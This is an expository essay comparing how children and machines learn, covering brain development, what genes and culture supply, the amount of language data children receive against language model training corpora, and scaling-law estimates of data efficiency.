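The energy explanation also has theoretical support. *A model for brain life history evolution* calculates the best way for an individual to divide a limited energy budget between brain and body. It predicts slow childhood growth followed by a spurt, much as in real children.

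The explanation works best for early and middle childhood. According to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, the brain reaches about its adult volume around age six, and its energy demand then declines. Yet people take more than a decade after that to become adults.

The energy and learning explanations may also be connected. *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* suggests that learning and growth compete for a young ape's energy. Young orangutans learn most of their skills in infancy, and they stop depending on their mothers' milk sooner where there is less to learn. If learning and growth also compete in human children, then learning accounts for part of the large amount of energy their brains use.

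### Neurons that keep their own time

Neurons in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, take months or years to develop adult functions. They might develop slowly because they need experience to shape them. Biologists can test this by growing human neurons from stem cells in a dish, where they receive no sensory input to learn from.

Human neurons mature slowly. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, produced human cortical neurons that all formed at about the same time and followed them to day 100 of the experiment. The cells' branches, electrical signals and connections developed gradually. When earlier researchers transplanted neurons into mouse brains, mouse neurons took four weeks to develop an adult-like form and connections, while human neurons took nine months. The timing must therefore come largely from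 within the cells.

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, help set the pace at which neurons mature. Iwata, Planque and colleagues (2023) compared them in human and mouse neurons. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), young neurons had few mitochondria, which were fragmented and produced little energy. As the neurons matured, their mitochondria became more numerous, larger and more active, and this happened faster in mice.

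Experiments suggest that mitochondrial metabolism affects how fast neurons mature and is not just a side effect of maturing. According to the review *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models*, raising it makes human neurons mature faster, in a dish and in a living brain, and lowering it makes mouse neurons mature more slowly.

The other part that researchers have identified is epigenetic, which means it controls which genes a cell can use without changing the DNA. Young human neurons contain proteins that hold back the genes for maturity, and the levels of these proteins fall slowly. Ciceri and colleagues took 21 genes whose activity falls in this way and disabled them one at a time. Disabling 12 of them made the neurons' calcium signals significantly stronger, a sign of maturity. Briefly blocking some of these proteins in the cells that give rise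 to neurons had a similar effect on the neurons that formed later, so those cells set the pace before the neurons exist.

Some of the brain's slowness in maturing would therefore remain even if a child had nothing to learn. It is unclear how much, because nine months in a mouse is much shorter than two decades in a person, and human cortical circuits keep maturing for years after birth.

### Grandmothers, helpers and helpless infants

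The grandmother hypothesis explains late maturity as a consequence of long life. *Mammalian brain development and our grandmothering life history* (Hawkes and Finlay, 2018) starts from the fact that large mammalian brains take a long time to build. Humans mature slowly but are weaned early, at about two and a half years among foragers, compared with five among chimpanzees. According to the hypothesis, our ancestors came to rely on foods that newly weaned children couldn't manage for themselves. Grandmothers who helped feed these children freed their daughters to have another baby, so long-lived women left more descendants.

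Longer lives mean a lower death rate *M*. By the formula given earlier, a lower *M* favours breeding later, even if the extra years only add body size. Learning would then make good use of the delay without having caused it.

Gurven and colleagues predict from this that people should become proficient foragers soon after they reach adult size. The late peaks among Tsimane hunters count against it, but Koster and colleagues' figure of 89% at age 18 fits it fairly well. Hawkes and Finlay still see a role for learning. They emphasise that early weaning brings a child into contact with many carers while its brain is still very open to change.

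Children's work can make their long childhood easier for adults to support. *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation* describes a view of childhood as a helping stage, in which children do jobs suited to their size and adults give them better food in exchange. Hagen simulated forager families with a birth every three or four years and found a large energy shortage in the parents' middle age. Food from older children and older relatives helped to cover the shortage, as did the end of childbearing.

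Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose that intelligence evolved to look after babies. Large-brained babies must be born early to fit through the birth canal, early babies are helpless, and helpless babies need intelligent parents, who have large brains. In their model, a child's chance of surviving from birth to maturity is

*P* = e^(−*M*γ/*I*)

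where *M* is now the time the child takes to mature, *I* is the parent's intelligence and γ sets the level of danger. Doubling the parent's intelligence halves the death rate, so a child with a 50% chance of surviving would have a 71% chance instead.

Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations. Populations that started with large enough brains and early enough births evolved ever larger brains and ever earlier births, while the others did not. Children in the model don't need to learn anything. A long childhood is a risk that comes with a large brain, and intelligent parents reduce that risk.

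To test the idea, Piantadosi and Kidd used weaning age to measure how helpless primate infants are. Weaning age predicted adult intelligence well, with a standardised coefficient of 0.78 after correction for shared ancestry. But the measure doesn't extend well to humans, who wean earlier than chimpanzees and so would count as less helpless. The brain comparisons between species also suggest that human babies are not born especially early for apes. Piantadosi and Kidd say that the theory "should be viewed tentatively".

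### How learning could favour a slow clock

Learning could still be the reason for a long childhood even if neurons have an internal clock. The epigenetic barrier could be how human neurons stay immature, and the benefits of learning could be why evolution kept them that way. Similarly, sweat glands are how people sweat, and people have them because they need to stay cool.

The most likely benefit of slow development is a longer period in which experience can reshape the brain. Casimir (2024), in a doctoral thesis on mitochondria and neurons, writes that slow development extends the critical periods of learning, when experience affects brain circuits most strongly. If the circuits that tell speech sounds apart settled within a week, they would be tuned to whatever the baby heard that week. Longer critical periods benefit a species more when its young have more to learn.

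Biologists can make neurons mature faster by disabling a single gene. Mutations with similar effects have probably arisen many times in human evolution, and we would expect them to have spread if faster maturation were purely beneficial. This suggests that slow maturation may help learning. But many of the genes that Ciceri and colleagues disabled regulate large numbers of other genes, so such mutations could be harmful for reasons unrelated to learning.

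Slow development might also build a better brain. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes transplants in which human neurons at first grew their branches more slowly than chimpanzee neurons but ended up with more complex branches. *The tempo of brain development*, from the University of Geneva, reports experiments in which speeding up the production of neurons left the brain with fewer of them and slowing it down produced more.

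Researchers could separate these possibilities by speeding up the development of an animal's neurons, without changing their number or final shape, and seeing whether the animal learns less. Iwata and colleagues say that tools for changing the speed of development could let researchers test how it affects brain function and plasticity. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that slow development evolved because it helps learning is plausible but unproven.

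### Machines have no bodies to grow

Most of these causes don't apply to a machine. An AI system has no growing muscles that compete for food, no mitochondria that need to multiply, and no need to delay breeding until it is big enough. Only the explanations based on learning and exploring also apply to machines, and the field tests give limited support to them as the reason childhood lasts as long as it does.

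If human neurons evolved to mature slowly because this helps learning, an artificial learner may need something similar. Engineers usually reduce the size of the changes to a neural network's weights towards the end of training, so that early experience alters the network a lot and later experience refines it. If they do this too soon, the network may stop improving before it has learnt all it could. But they set this schedule by the number of updates, not years, so an artificial learner could presumably end its period of large changes sooner if it took in experience faster than a child does.

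Foraging is also only a small part of what general intelligence can do, so children's early competence at it doesn't prove that all learning is quick. The Tsimane hunters are the best evidence here that some learning is slow, since they kept improving long after their bodies and brains had finished growing. But most of the men hunted only about twice a week, or about 2,000 times in twenty years. Someone who hunted every day would reach that total in less than six years.

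## What genes and culture supply before individual learning

A Tsimane boy who starts learning to hunt already knows that an animal still exists after it runs behind a tree, and he can ask his father where it might have gone. A neural network that starts from random weights has neither this knowledge nor this kind of help.

People often respond to comparisons between human and machine learning by saying that evolution was our pretraining. On this view, our ancestors did the slow part of the learning over hundreds of millions of years, and childhood is more like fine-tuning. If so, the length of childhood greatly understates how much learning general intelligence needs, and anyone who builds a machine from scratch has to make up the difference.

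### Why the genome can't list the brain's connections

Pretraining stores its results in a model's weights. The closest equivalent in a brain is its synapses, the connections between neurons. The genome is too small for evolution to have set each synapse individually.

Human DNA is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how much of the brain's structure people can share, compares this to an old compact disc. The figure is a generous estimate of how much genes can specify about the brain, since it assumes that every base pair is devoted to the brain.

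According to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Storing one bit per synapse would take 10^14 bits, about 17,000 times what the genome holds. But a list of connections also has to identify the neuron each one leads to, which takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits, per connection. The list would therefore need roughly 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or 600,000 times the size of the genome.

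Some animals have genomes large enough to specify every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries, while its genome holds about 200 million bits. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's.

The 27 billion parameters that the language model LongCat-Flash uses on each token take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 70 times the size of the human genome. Whatever evolution passed on to us must therefore be much more compact than the weights of a pretrained model.

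### What fits in 750 megabytes

A short rule can describe a large structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes the wiring of a grid of any size. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that rules in the genome account for most animal behaviour. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their own species.

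Zador treats humans as an outlier because we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, but he thinks much of our learning fills in an innate scaffold. Young rats, similarly, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but the map's contents depend on where the rat lives.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a small set of wiring rules can carry. They gave every neuron in an image-recognition network a binary label, much as real neurons carry identifying molecules on their surfaces. A second, much smaller network served as the genome: it took the labels of any two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large one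 from the small one, and repeated the cycle. They wanted a genome *G* that minimises

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*)

where *E*₀ is the rebuilt network's error before it does any learning of its own, *H* is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets the penalty for complexity.

A network that reads handwritten digits reached 94% accuracy with no further training when it was built from a genome 322 times smaller than the network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, accuracy was still 79%. A random network gets 10%, and a fully trained one gets about 98%.

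However, in a harder test with colour photographs, the rebuilt networks started further along the same learning curve as random ones but did not learn any faster. The genome for digits slightly slowed a network down when it was learning to recognise clothes.

Humans would benefit more from an inheritance that speeds up later learning, since they have to learn skills such as driving after birth. Shuvaev and colleagues found one sign of this when they gave a new network only the rules for the first two layers of the photograph network, and it learned to read house numbers more quickly. Early layers usually detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for almost any image. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes evolution as lossy compression, which would keep the regularities in our ancestors' experience and drop the details.

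*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated from a small code solved two test tasks more efficiently than directly trained networks, and kept that advantage as the tasks got harder. But these networks are small, and nobody has come close to the compression that a human brain would need.

### Evolved rewards and practice before birth

The genome can also influence what a brain learns by setting the brain's goals. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argues that AI research has neglected this. Language models learn mainly from one simple loss function, the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave different brain areas many specific loss functions that turn on at different ages,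 so that development follows a curriculum.

Marblestone uses an idea from Steven Byrnes to explain how genes could reward or punish things that our ancestors never met. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, have inborn reactions, like flinching when something small and dark scuttles towards us. Other parts learn to predict the flinch. Once they connect it with the idea of a spider, hearing "there's a spider on your back" is frightening too, even though genes don't encode English.

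This would let a small genome steer a lot of learning. We can't infer from this how much experience the steering saves. Marblestone also calls his emphasis on loss functions a personal hunch.

Innate preferences may not need to be strong or elaborate. *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (Queen Mary University of London) describes a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which several weak biases together guide an animal with no experience. Combining cues reduces false alarms.

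Genes can even supply training data, in the form of waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before birth. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained neural networks on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in a newborn's visual system, although nobody had built in this organisation. An animal could therefore be born with organised vision even if its genes specify only a wave generator and a general way of learning.

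### Chicks and neural networks raised on the same views

The same laboratory, at Indiana University, has compared newborn chicks with machines by showing both the same things. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and kept each alone for a week with a single virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks saw this object beside an unfamiliar one, usually from new angles. They spent more time with the familiar object, so they could recognise it from views they had never seen.

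Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded images of what an animal moving around in it would see. They used 10,000 of these images to train convolutional networks, which are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Networks trained with five methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on the chicks' task, where guessing gives 50%.

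Part of this ability came from the design alone. A 34-layer network with random weights scored 76.1%, and one training method raised this only to 80.3%. A 10-layer network started at 60.1%, and the same method raised it to 88.9%. In this task, a designer could replace some learning with structure, but the network that relied more on learning scored higher after training.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found that vision transformers matched the chicks after training on 80,000 images, even though these models have fewer built-in assumptions about space and a reputation for needing huge amounts of data. The paper estimates that a newborn takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, if it learns from ten a second and sleeps half the time. At that rate, the chicks took in about 3 million in their first week. The transformers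 went through their 80,000 images 100 times, or 8 million presentations. By this rough count, neither learner was dramatically more efficient.

The researchers measured most of the networks' scores by training a simple classifier on top of each network with the correct answers supplied, which is help the chicks didn't have. The networks also learned passively from recorded images. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), artificial agents had to move around and choose what to look at, as chicks do. They developed a preference for the familiar object but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, so they did far worse than the chicks.

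Chicks also have some expectations that experience doesn't easily change. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) describes four chicks raised in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events, the chicks still looked for the object behind the screen where it had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

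The sample was only eight chicks, but every bird showed the same result. Wood and colleagues suggest that this expectation forms before hatching, through retinal waves and a learning rule that links events close together in time. They also suggest that a critical period may then fix it in place. Some experience can still disrupt it, since chicks that see objects jump around in plain view develop poorer object permanence.

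Samantha Wood, who runs these studies with Justin Wood, argued in a 2026 talk that perception and thought can emerge from general-purpose networks in specialised bodies. If so, what animals inherit includes a body that collects good training data. The evidence so far mostly concerns vision in chicks, so it is only weak evidence about human reasoning.

### Removing and adding knowledge in video games

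People usually learn a new video game in minutes, while a reinforcement learning program may need millions of actions. To find out how much people's existing knowledge helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door without touching spikes or monsters. They then made versions that looked different but had the same underlying structure, and had 120 new people play each one.

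| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides which surfaces are usable | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Usable surfaces are hidden and no longer look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

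These changes might have made the game harder for any player, so Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program on versions of a smaller game. Three of the four changes they tried had no significant effect on the program's performance. The fourth, which made similar things no longer look alike, almost doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its convolutional design also relies on similarity.

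We can use these results to estimate roughly how much of the gap comes from visual knowledge. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, while the program needed about 4 million, or some 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the cues in the larger game slowed people down by a factor of 11. If it did the same in the smaller game, the program would still need about 120 times as many actions as people.

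A better learning algorithm explains at most part of the remaining gap. The players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. Many people gave up on the hardest version, so the 20-minute average may understate its difficulty. The program dates from 2018, before large improvements in how much such systems learn from limited practice.

The program had one important prior, a built-in reward for curiosity. A standard algorithm without it did not come close to finishing the smaller game in 10 million actions. This supports Marblestone's view that the right reward can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs, at least in a game that gives no score until the end.

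The most useful cues were also the ones that infants learn to use earliest. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months. Children must learn about keys and ladders even later, from experience. The experiment therefore measures what people know when they start playing, much of which they learned in childhood rather than inherited through evolution.

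Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave a program human-like concepts. Their program, EMPA, starts out with the ideas of objects, agents, collisions and goals. It considers possible sets of rules for a game and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

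*p*(rules | observations) ∝ *p*(observations | rules) × *p*(rules)

With ten kinds of object, EMPA must choose among more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games. If all the games are equally likely, the answers to about 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one, since log₂(3.6 × 10^37) ≈ 125. EMPA looks for informative evidence by causing collisions between objects that it hasn't yet observed touching.

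The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, in which every object appeared as a coloured block. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 of the games. A conventional deep learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45 of those.

EMPA shows how much the right concepts can reduce learning time, but it had an easier job than a person does. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It also described the rules in the same language programmers had used to write the games. The concepts weren't enough on their own, because EMPA failed at many games when the researchers made it explore at random. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people get such concepts and whether a machine could learn them from experience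 alone.

### Culture as a second inheritance

Humans also inherit what earlier generations learned. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this inheritance is why human capabilities grew so suddenly. (A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in what an AI can do.) In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Once people could teach their children, knowledge began to accumulate.

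To compare the speeds of culture and evolution, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

The figure is only illustrative, because it counts a brain update and a generation of natural selection as equal steps, and the one in 10,000 is a guess. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number. If human brains improved gradually while culture developed rapidly, a sudden rise in human abilities doesn't imply a sudden improvement in how individuals learned.

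Pope concludes that what caused the human jump in ability won't cause one in AI, because developers don't put most of their computing power into learners whose knowledge they then throw away. He still thinks AI systems that do AI research could lead to rapid progress.

Genes can give a newborn some knowledge directly, whereas each child has to learn what culture supplies. That takes time, but it gives the child the results of thousands of years of other people's trial and error. An adult's abilities therefore reflect far more experience than one person could gather in 20 years. Language models also learn from these results when they train on human writing.

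Children can also add to what they receive. In the late 1970s, new schools in Managua, Nicaragua, brought together deaf children who had no common sign language. Their teachers focused on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children began to sign to one another. Younger children who joined later made the signing more regular and complex, and it became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

These children built grammar that nobody had taught them, which suggests that they brought strong expectations or learning abilities of their own. Linguists disagree about whether these expectations or abilities are specific to language. But the children also needed a community, and the language developed as new groups of children learned from older ones.

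### Does a machine have to repeat evolution?

People pick up new games quickly largely because of what they already know. But they learn most of that in childhood, so it can't explain why children learn so well. Explaining that requires something innate, and the information that specifies it has to fit in the genome.

Researchers disagree about what genes contribute to learning. Evolution may have found much better learning rules and rewards than engineers use now, and a machine with them might need no more experience than a child. Or today's networks may already learn about as well as brains when given the same data, as the chick studies suggest for object recognition. The experiments so far don't settle this, because the machines that matched animals or people did so on narrow tasks and with some help.

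To build general intelligence, developers only need something that does the same job as the human genome, which holds at most 750 megabytes. They can look for it by studying brains or by using more efficient searches than natural selection. Rerunning evolution would be far out of reach, since Ajeya Cotra estimates that it would take about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times her figure for a human lifetime. Even a short program could still be very hard to find, but once somebody has found it, they can copy it to another machine in seconds.

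## Language: children's words and models' training data

Language allows the most direct comparison between human and machine learning, because we can count the words that children and models learn from. A child may start with much better learning machinery than a network with random weights, but still has to learn a language by hearing, seeing or reading it.

### Counting the words

In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years come to about 105,000 hours, so the person takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

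According to the psychologist Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), children hear from about 100,000 words a month in the quietest surroundings to about a million in the most talkative. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year.

| Learner | Words so far |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
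| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who has heard little speech and doesn't read | 30 million |
| Adult, at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million |
| Twenty-year-old who has heard a lot and reads a lot | 400 million |
| DeepSeek's largest V4 model | About 25 trillion |

The last row converts the model's 33 trillion training tokens to words at three-quarters of a word per token. The model was trained on about 60,000 times as much language as the keen reader took in, and 800,000 times as much as the twenty-year-old at the bottom of Frank's range. In 2023, Frank estimated the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times. The gap has grown since because developers now train models on much more text.

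Frank's lower figures are better evidence of how much language a capable mind needs. Frank points out that a child who hears little speech can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Most people take in far more language than such a child, but that doesn't show that they need it.

The people and the model also haven't learned the same things. A frontier model's training text covers many languages, a great deal of computer code and more facts than any person knows. A model that only had to know what a typical twenty-year-old knows could presumably learn it from less text. Researchers also tend to give models harder tests than they give children. Frank doesn't think the harder tests account for the whole gap, since adults can pass most of them too.

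### What the senses add

Children learn from more than words. They usually hear "cup" when there is a cup to look at, so a word count leaves out most of the data they receive.

In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain more than 50 times as much data as a large language model's training text contains. He assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second. Koch and colleagues' 2006 measurements of guinea pig retinas imply an average of about 10 bits a second for each human fibre, about an eighth of LeCun's figure.

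Each eye has about a million fibres. If we add 20% for the second eye, which sees mostly the same scene, and allow 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the eyes have sent

10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A token of text carries roughly 4 bits of information, so 33 trillion tokens carry about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure the child has received about 18 times as much data as the language model.

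Patel reaches a very different result by counting in tokens. He estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still at least a hundred times less than the model's text. That is tens or hundreds of tokens per waking second, while the eyes send about 12 million bits per second. The estimates are so far apart because most of what the eyes send is repetitive. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits and learns almost nothing. There is no agreed way to convert sight into words, and a fair comparison would also have to include the images that many current models train on.

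The amount of sensory data children take in, mostly through vision, probably doesn't explain how they learn from so few words. The best argument against this explanation is that people born blind are no less intelligent than sighted people, and neither are deafblind people.

Patel adds that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because signing is language too, and a deaf child in a family of fluent signers may take in about as much language as a hearing child.

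Some kinds of sensory experience could still matter a great deal. Blind children touch things, move around and talk with people about what they are doing. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* describes a theory that children learn quickly because they take an active part, for example by pointing at whatever interests them. The theory fits the facts about blind children, but testing it properly requires varying what a learner receives. Researchers can't ethically do that with children, so they use models.

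### Models with a child's share of language

The BabyLM challenge invites researchers to train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. In earlier rounds, changing the network's design and what it learns to predict helped most. Ordering the text from simple to difficult did not help.

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to the 2025 round that learned partly from feedback. A small student model wrote stories, and a larger teacher model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. This feedback made the student more likely to write stories that scored well. A student that read 90 million words and then had 1 million words of this training scored higher than one that read 500 million words without feedback.

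That is a large saving, but on a narrow measure. The teacher model that graded the stories had also trained the student model, and had itself been trained on trillions of tokens. Feedback did almost nothing for a student trained on only 20 million words. Most scores on the standard BabyLM tests barely changed, although the best-trained student's score for keeping track of objects and characters rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

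Other researchers train models on the experience of individual children. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used over 500 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings to match what the child heard with what the camera recorded at that moment. In the test, a network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the right picture out of four. Networks for all three children learned to link words with objects, across several network designs.

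The recordings cover an average of about two weeks of waking life per child, so a network doesn't need years of experience to learn what common words refer to. But the test used familiar things like balls, shoes and kitchens, and matching a word to a picture is a small part of knowing a language.

Grammar and general knowledge seem to need more data. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families. The models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

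| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55% | 50% |
| The family with the most text | 726,000 | 58% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67% | 50% |

These figures are for the GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters. A newer design that had done well in BabyLM also scored 67% on grammar when trained on all the families' text. The models did no better than chance on questions about which events are plausible in everyday life.

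We shouldn't conclude that the models learn grammar worse than children do, because a child who hears a million words a month has heard 2.8 million after about three months, well before saying a first word. Researchers can't yet repeat the experiment with everything one child hears, because nobody has recorded it. The main archive of speech to children holds only about 29 million words of English, from many families.

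A language model trained on only 100,000 words from one child's home mostly learns which words that family uses. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 such models on data from 16 children. Every child's models predicted speech in that child's home better than speech in other homes. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the model's own training text, although these made up only 6% of the words in the test. A simple program that counts short word sequences produced much the same pattern of similarities between homes (correlation 0.91).

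### Children get faster at learning words

Children may need to hear so few words because they get better at learning as they go. A toddler can hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) measured the strength of this effect using checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children marked the words their child could say. The children were 8 to 36 months old and were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

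In Frank's model, the odds that a child of age *t* says a particular word are proportional to

*t*^κ

If κ is 1, every month of listening counts equally, and if it is higher, later months count for more. Estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 12, a child's odds of saying a given word increase about ninefold between 20 and 24 months, because (24/20)¹² ≈ 8.9, compared with only 20% if κ were 1.

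Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they learned each word. The exponents clustered around 1, whether Frank followed one model through its training or compared separate models trained on different amounts of text.

Several things could cause the children's acceleration. Their memory improves and they process speech faster, and both changes may be partly due to brain maturation. They also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. If maturation is the main cause, a machine might skip the slow early stage by starting with mature hardware. If children speed up mainly because they learn how to learn, a machine may need a similar early stage, though it could get through it much faster than a child.

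The study can't separate these causes because it uses age as a proxy for experience. Parents' reports also partly reflect how well a child can pronounce words, which improves with age. The models were small and started from random weights, so the finding doesn't show that learning fails to accelerate in frontier models. Frank acknowledges that language models can learn to pick up new words from context, but says they usually need far more text than children receive to develop this ability.

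### How much data a bigger model could save

Larger models learn more from the same text. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, while frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters by Patel's estimate. Some people therefore think that humans learn from less data simply because their brains are bigger. We can check this with the scaling laws that developers use to plan training runs.

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study described a model's loss with the formula

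*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^a + *B*/*D*^b

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

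The amount of computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer with a fixed amount of it can therefore make the model 1% bigger by using about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by a% of its value and raises the data term by b% of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel out, so

a · *A*/*N*^a = b · *B*/*D*^b

A model with this split is called compute-optimal. Its size term is b/a times its data term, and together they come to

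(1 + b/a) · *B*/*D*^b

Now suppose the developer can use unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow until it equals the old total. The developer then needs only *D*′ tokens to reach the same loss, where

*B*/*D*′^b = (1 + b/a) · *B*/*D*^b

and therefore

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Making a compute-optimal model 20 times bigger, which is Patel's ratio of synapses to parameters, would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5. Even making it infinitely large would reduce the data by a factor of only 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the Chinchilla fit in 2024, but modest changes to the exponents make little difference. If both were 0.35, the largest possible reduction would be a factor of 7.2.

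The limit is higher for models that are not compute-optimal, such as the fairly small models that companies often train on extra text because they are cheaper to run. If a model's size term is twice its data term, unlimited parameters would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 3^(1/0.28), or about 50, which is still far less than 60,000.

Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation makes it unlikely that size alone explains the gap. But it compares models with the same loss, and people are worse than frontier models at guessing the next word, so they never reach the same loss. We therefore can't use the formula to estimate how much text a model would need to reason as well as a person while knowing much less.

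It also assumes that the law holds for models far larger than those in the study, and that a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter. The most important assumption is that developers train in the same way as DeepMind, which measured the exponents by training one type of network and using most of the text only once. Other training methods could give different exponents.

A better method could change the exponents, and small changes would have large effects. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text when b is 0.28, but would take only 3.4 times as much if b were 0.56. The formula also implies that 1% more text removes about 0.28% of the data term, however much the model has already learned. Frank found this kind of constant proportional return in GPT-2, but the children's returns increased, so children don't seem to follow the formula.

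### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use less data, because new text was easy to get and training on old text again takes computation. The simplest way to need less text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. After that, the benefit of repetition declines.

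With unlimited computation, a developer could go further by training a very large model, repeating the text many times and averaging the predictions of several models. The main danger is that a model memorises its text, so the developer would also use stronger regularisation, which discourages this. Feng and Frank tried different training settings on 100,000 to 1.6 million words. Longer training with stronger regularisation usually gave the best results, which suggests that the combination works at a child's scale.

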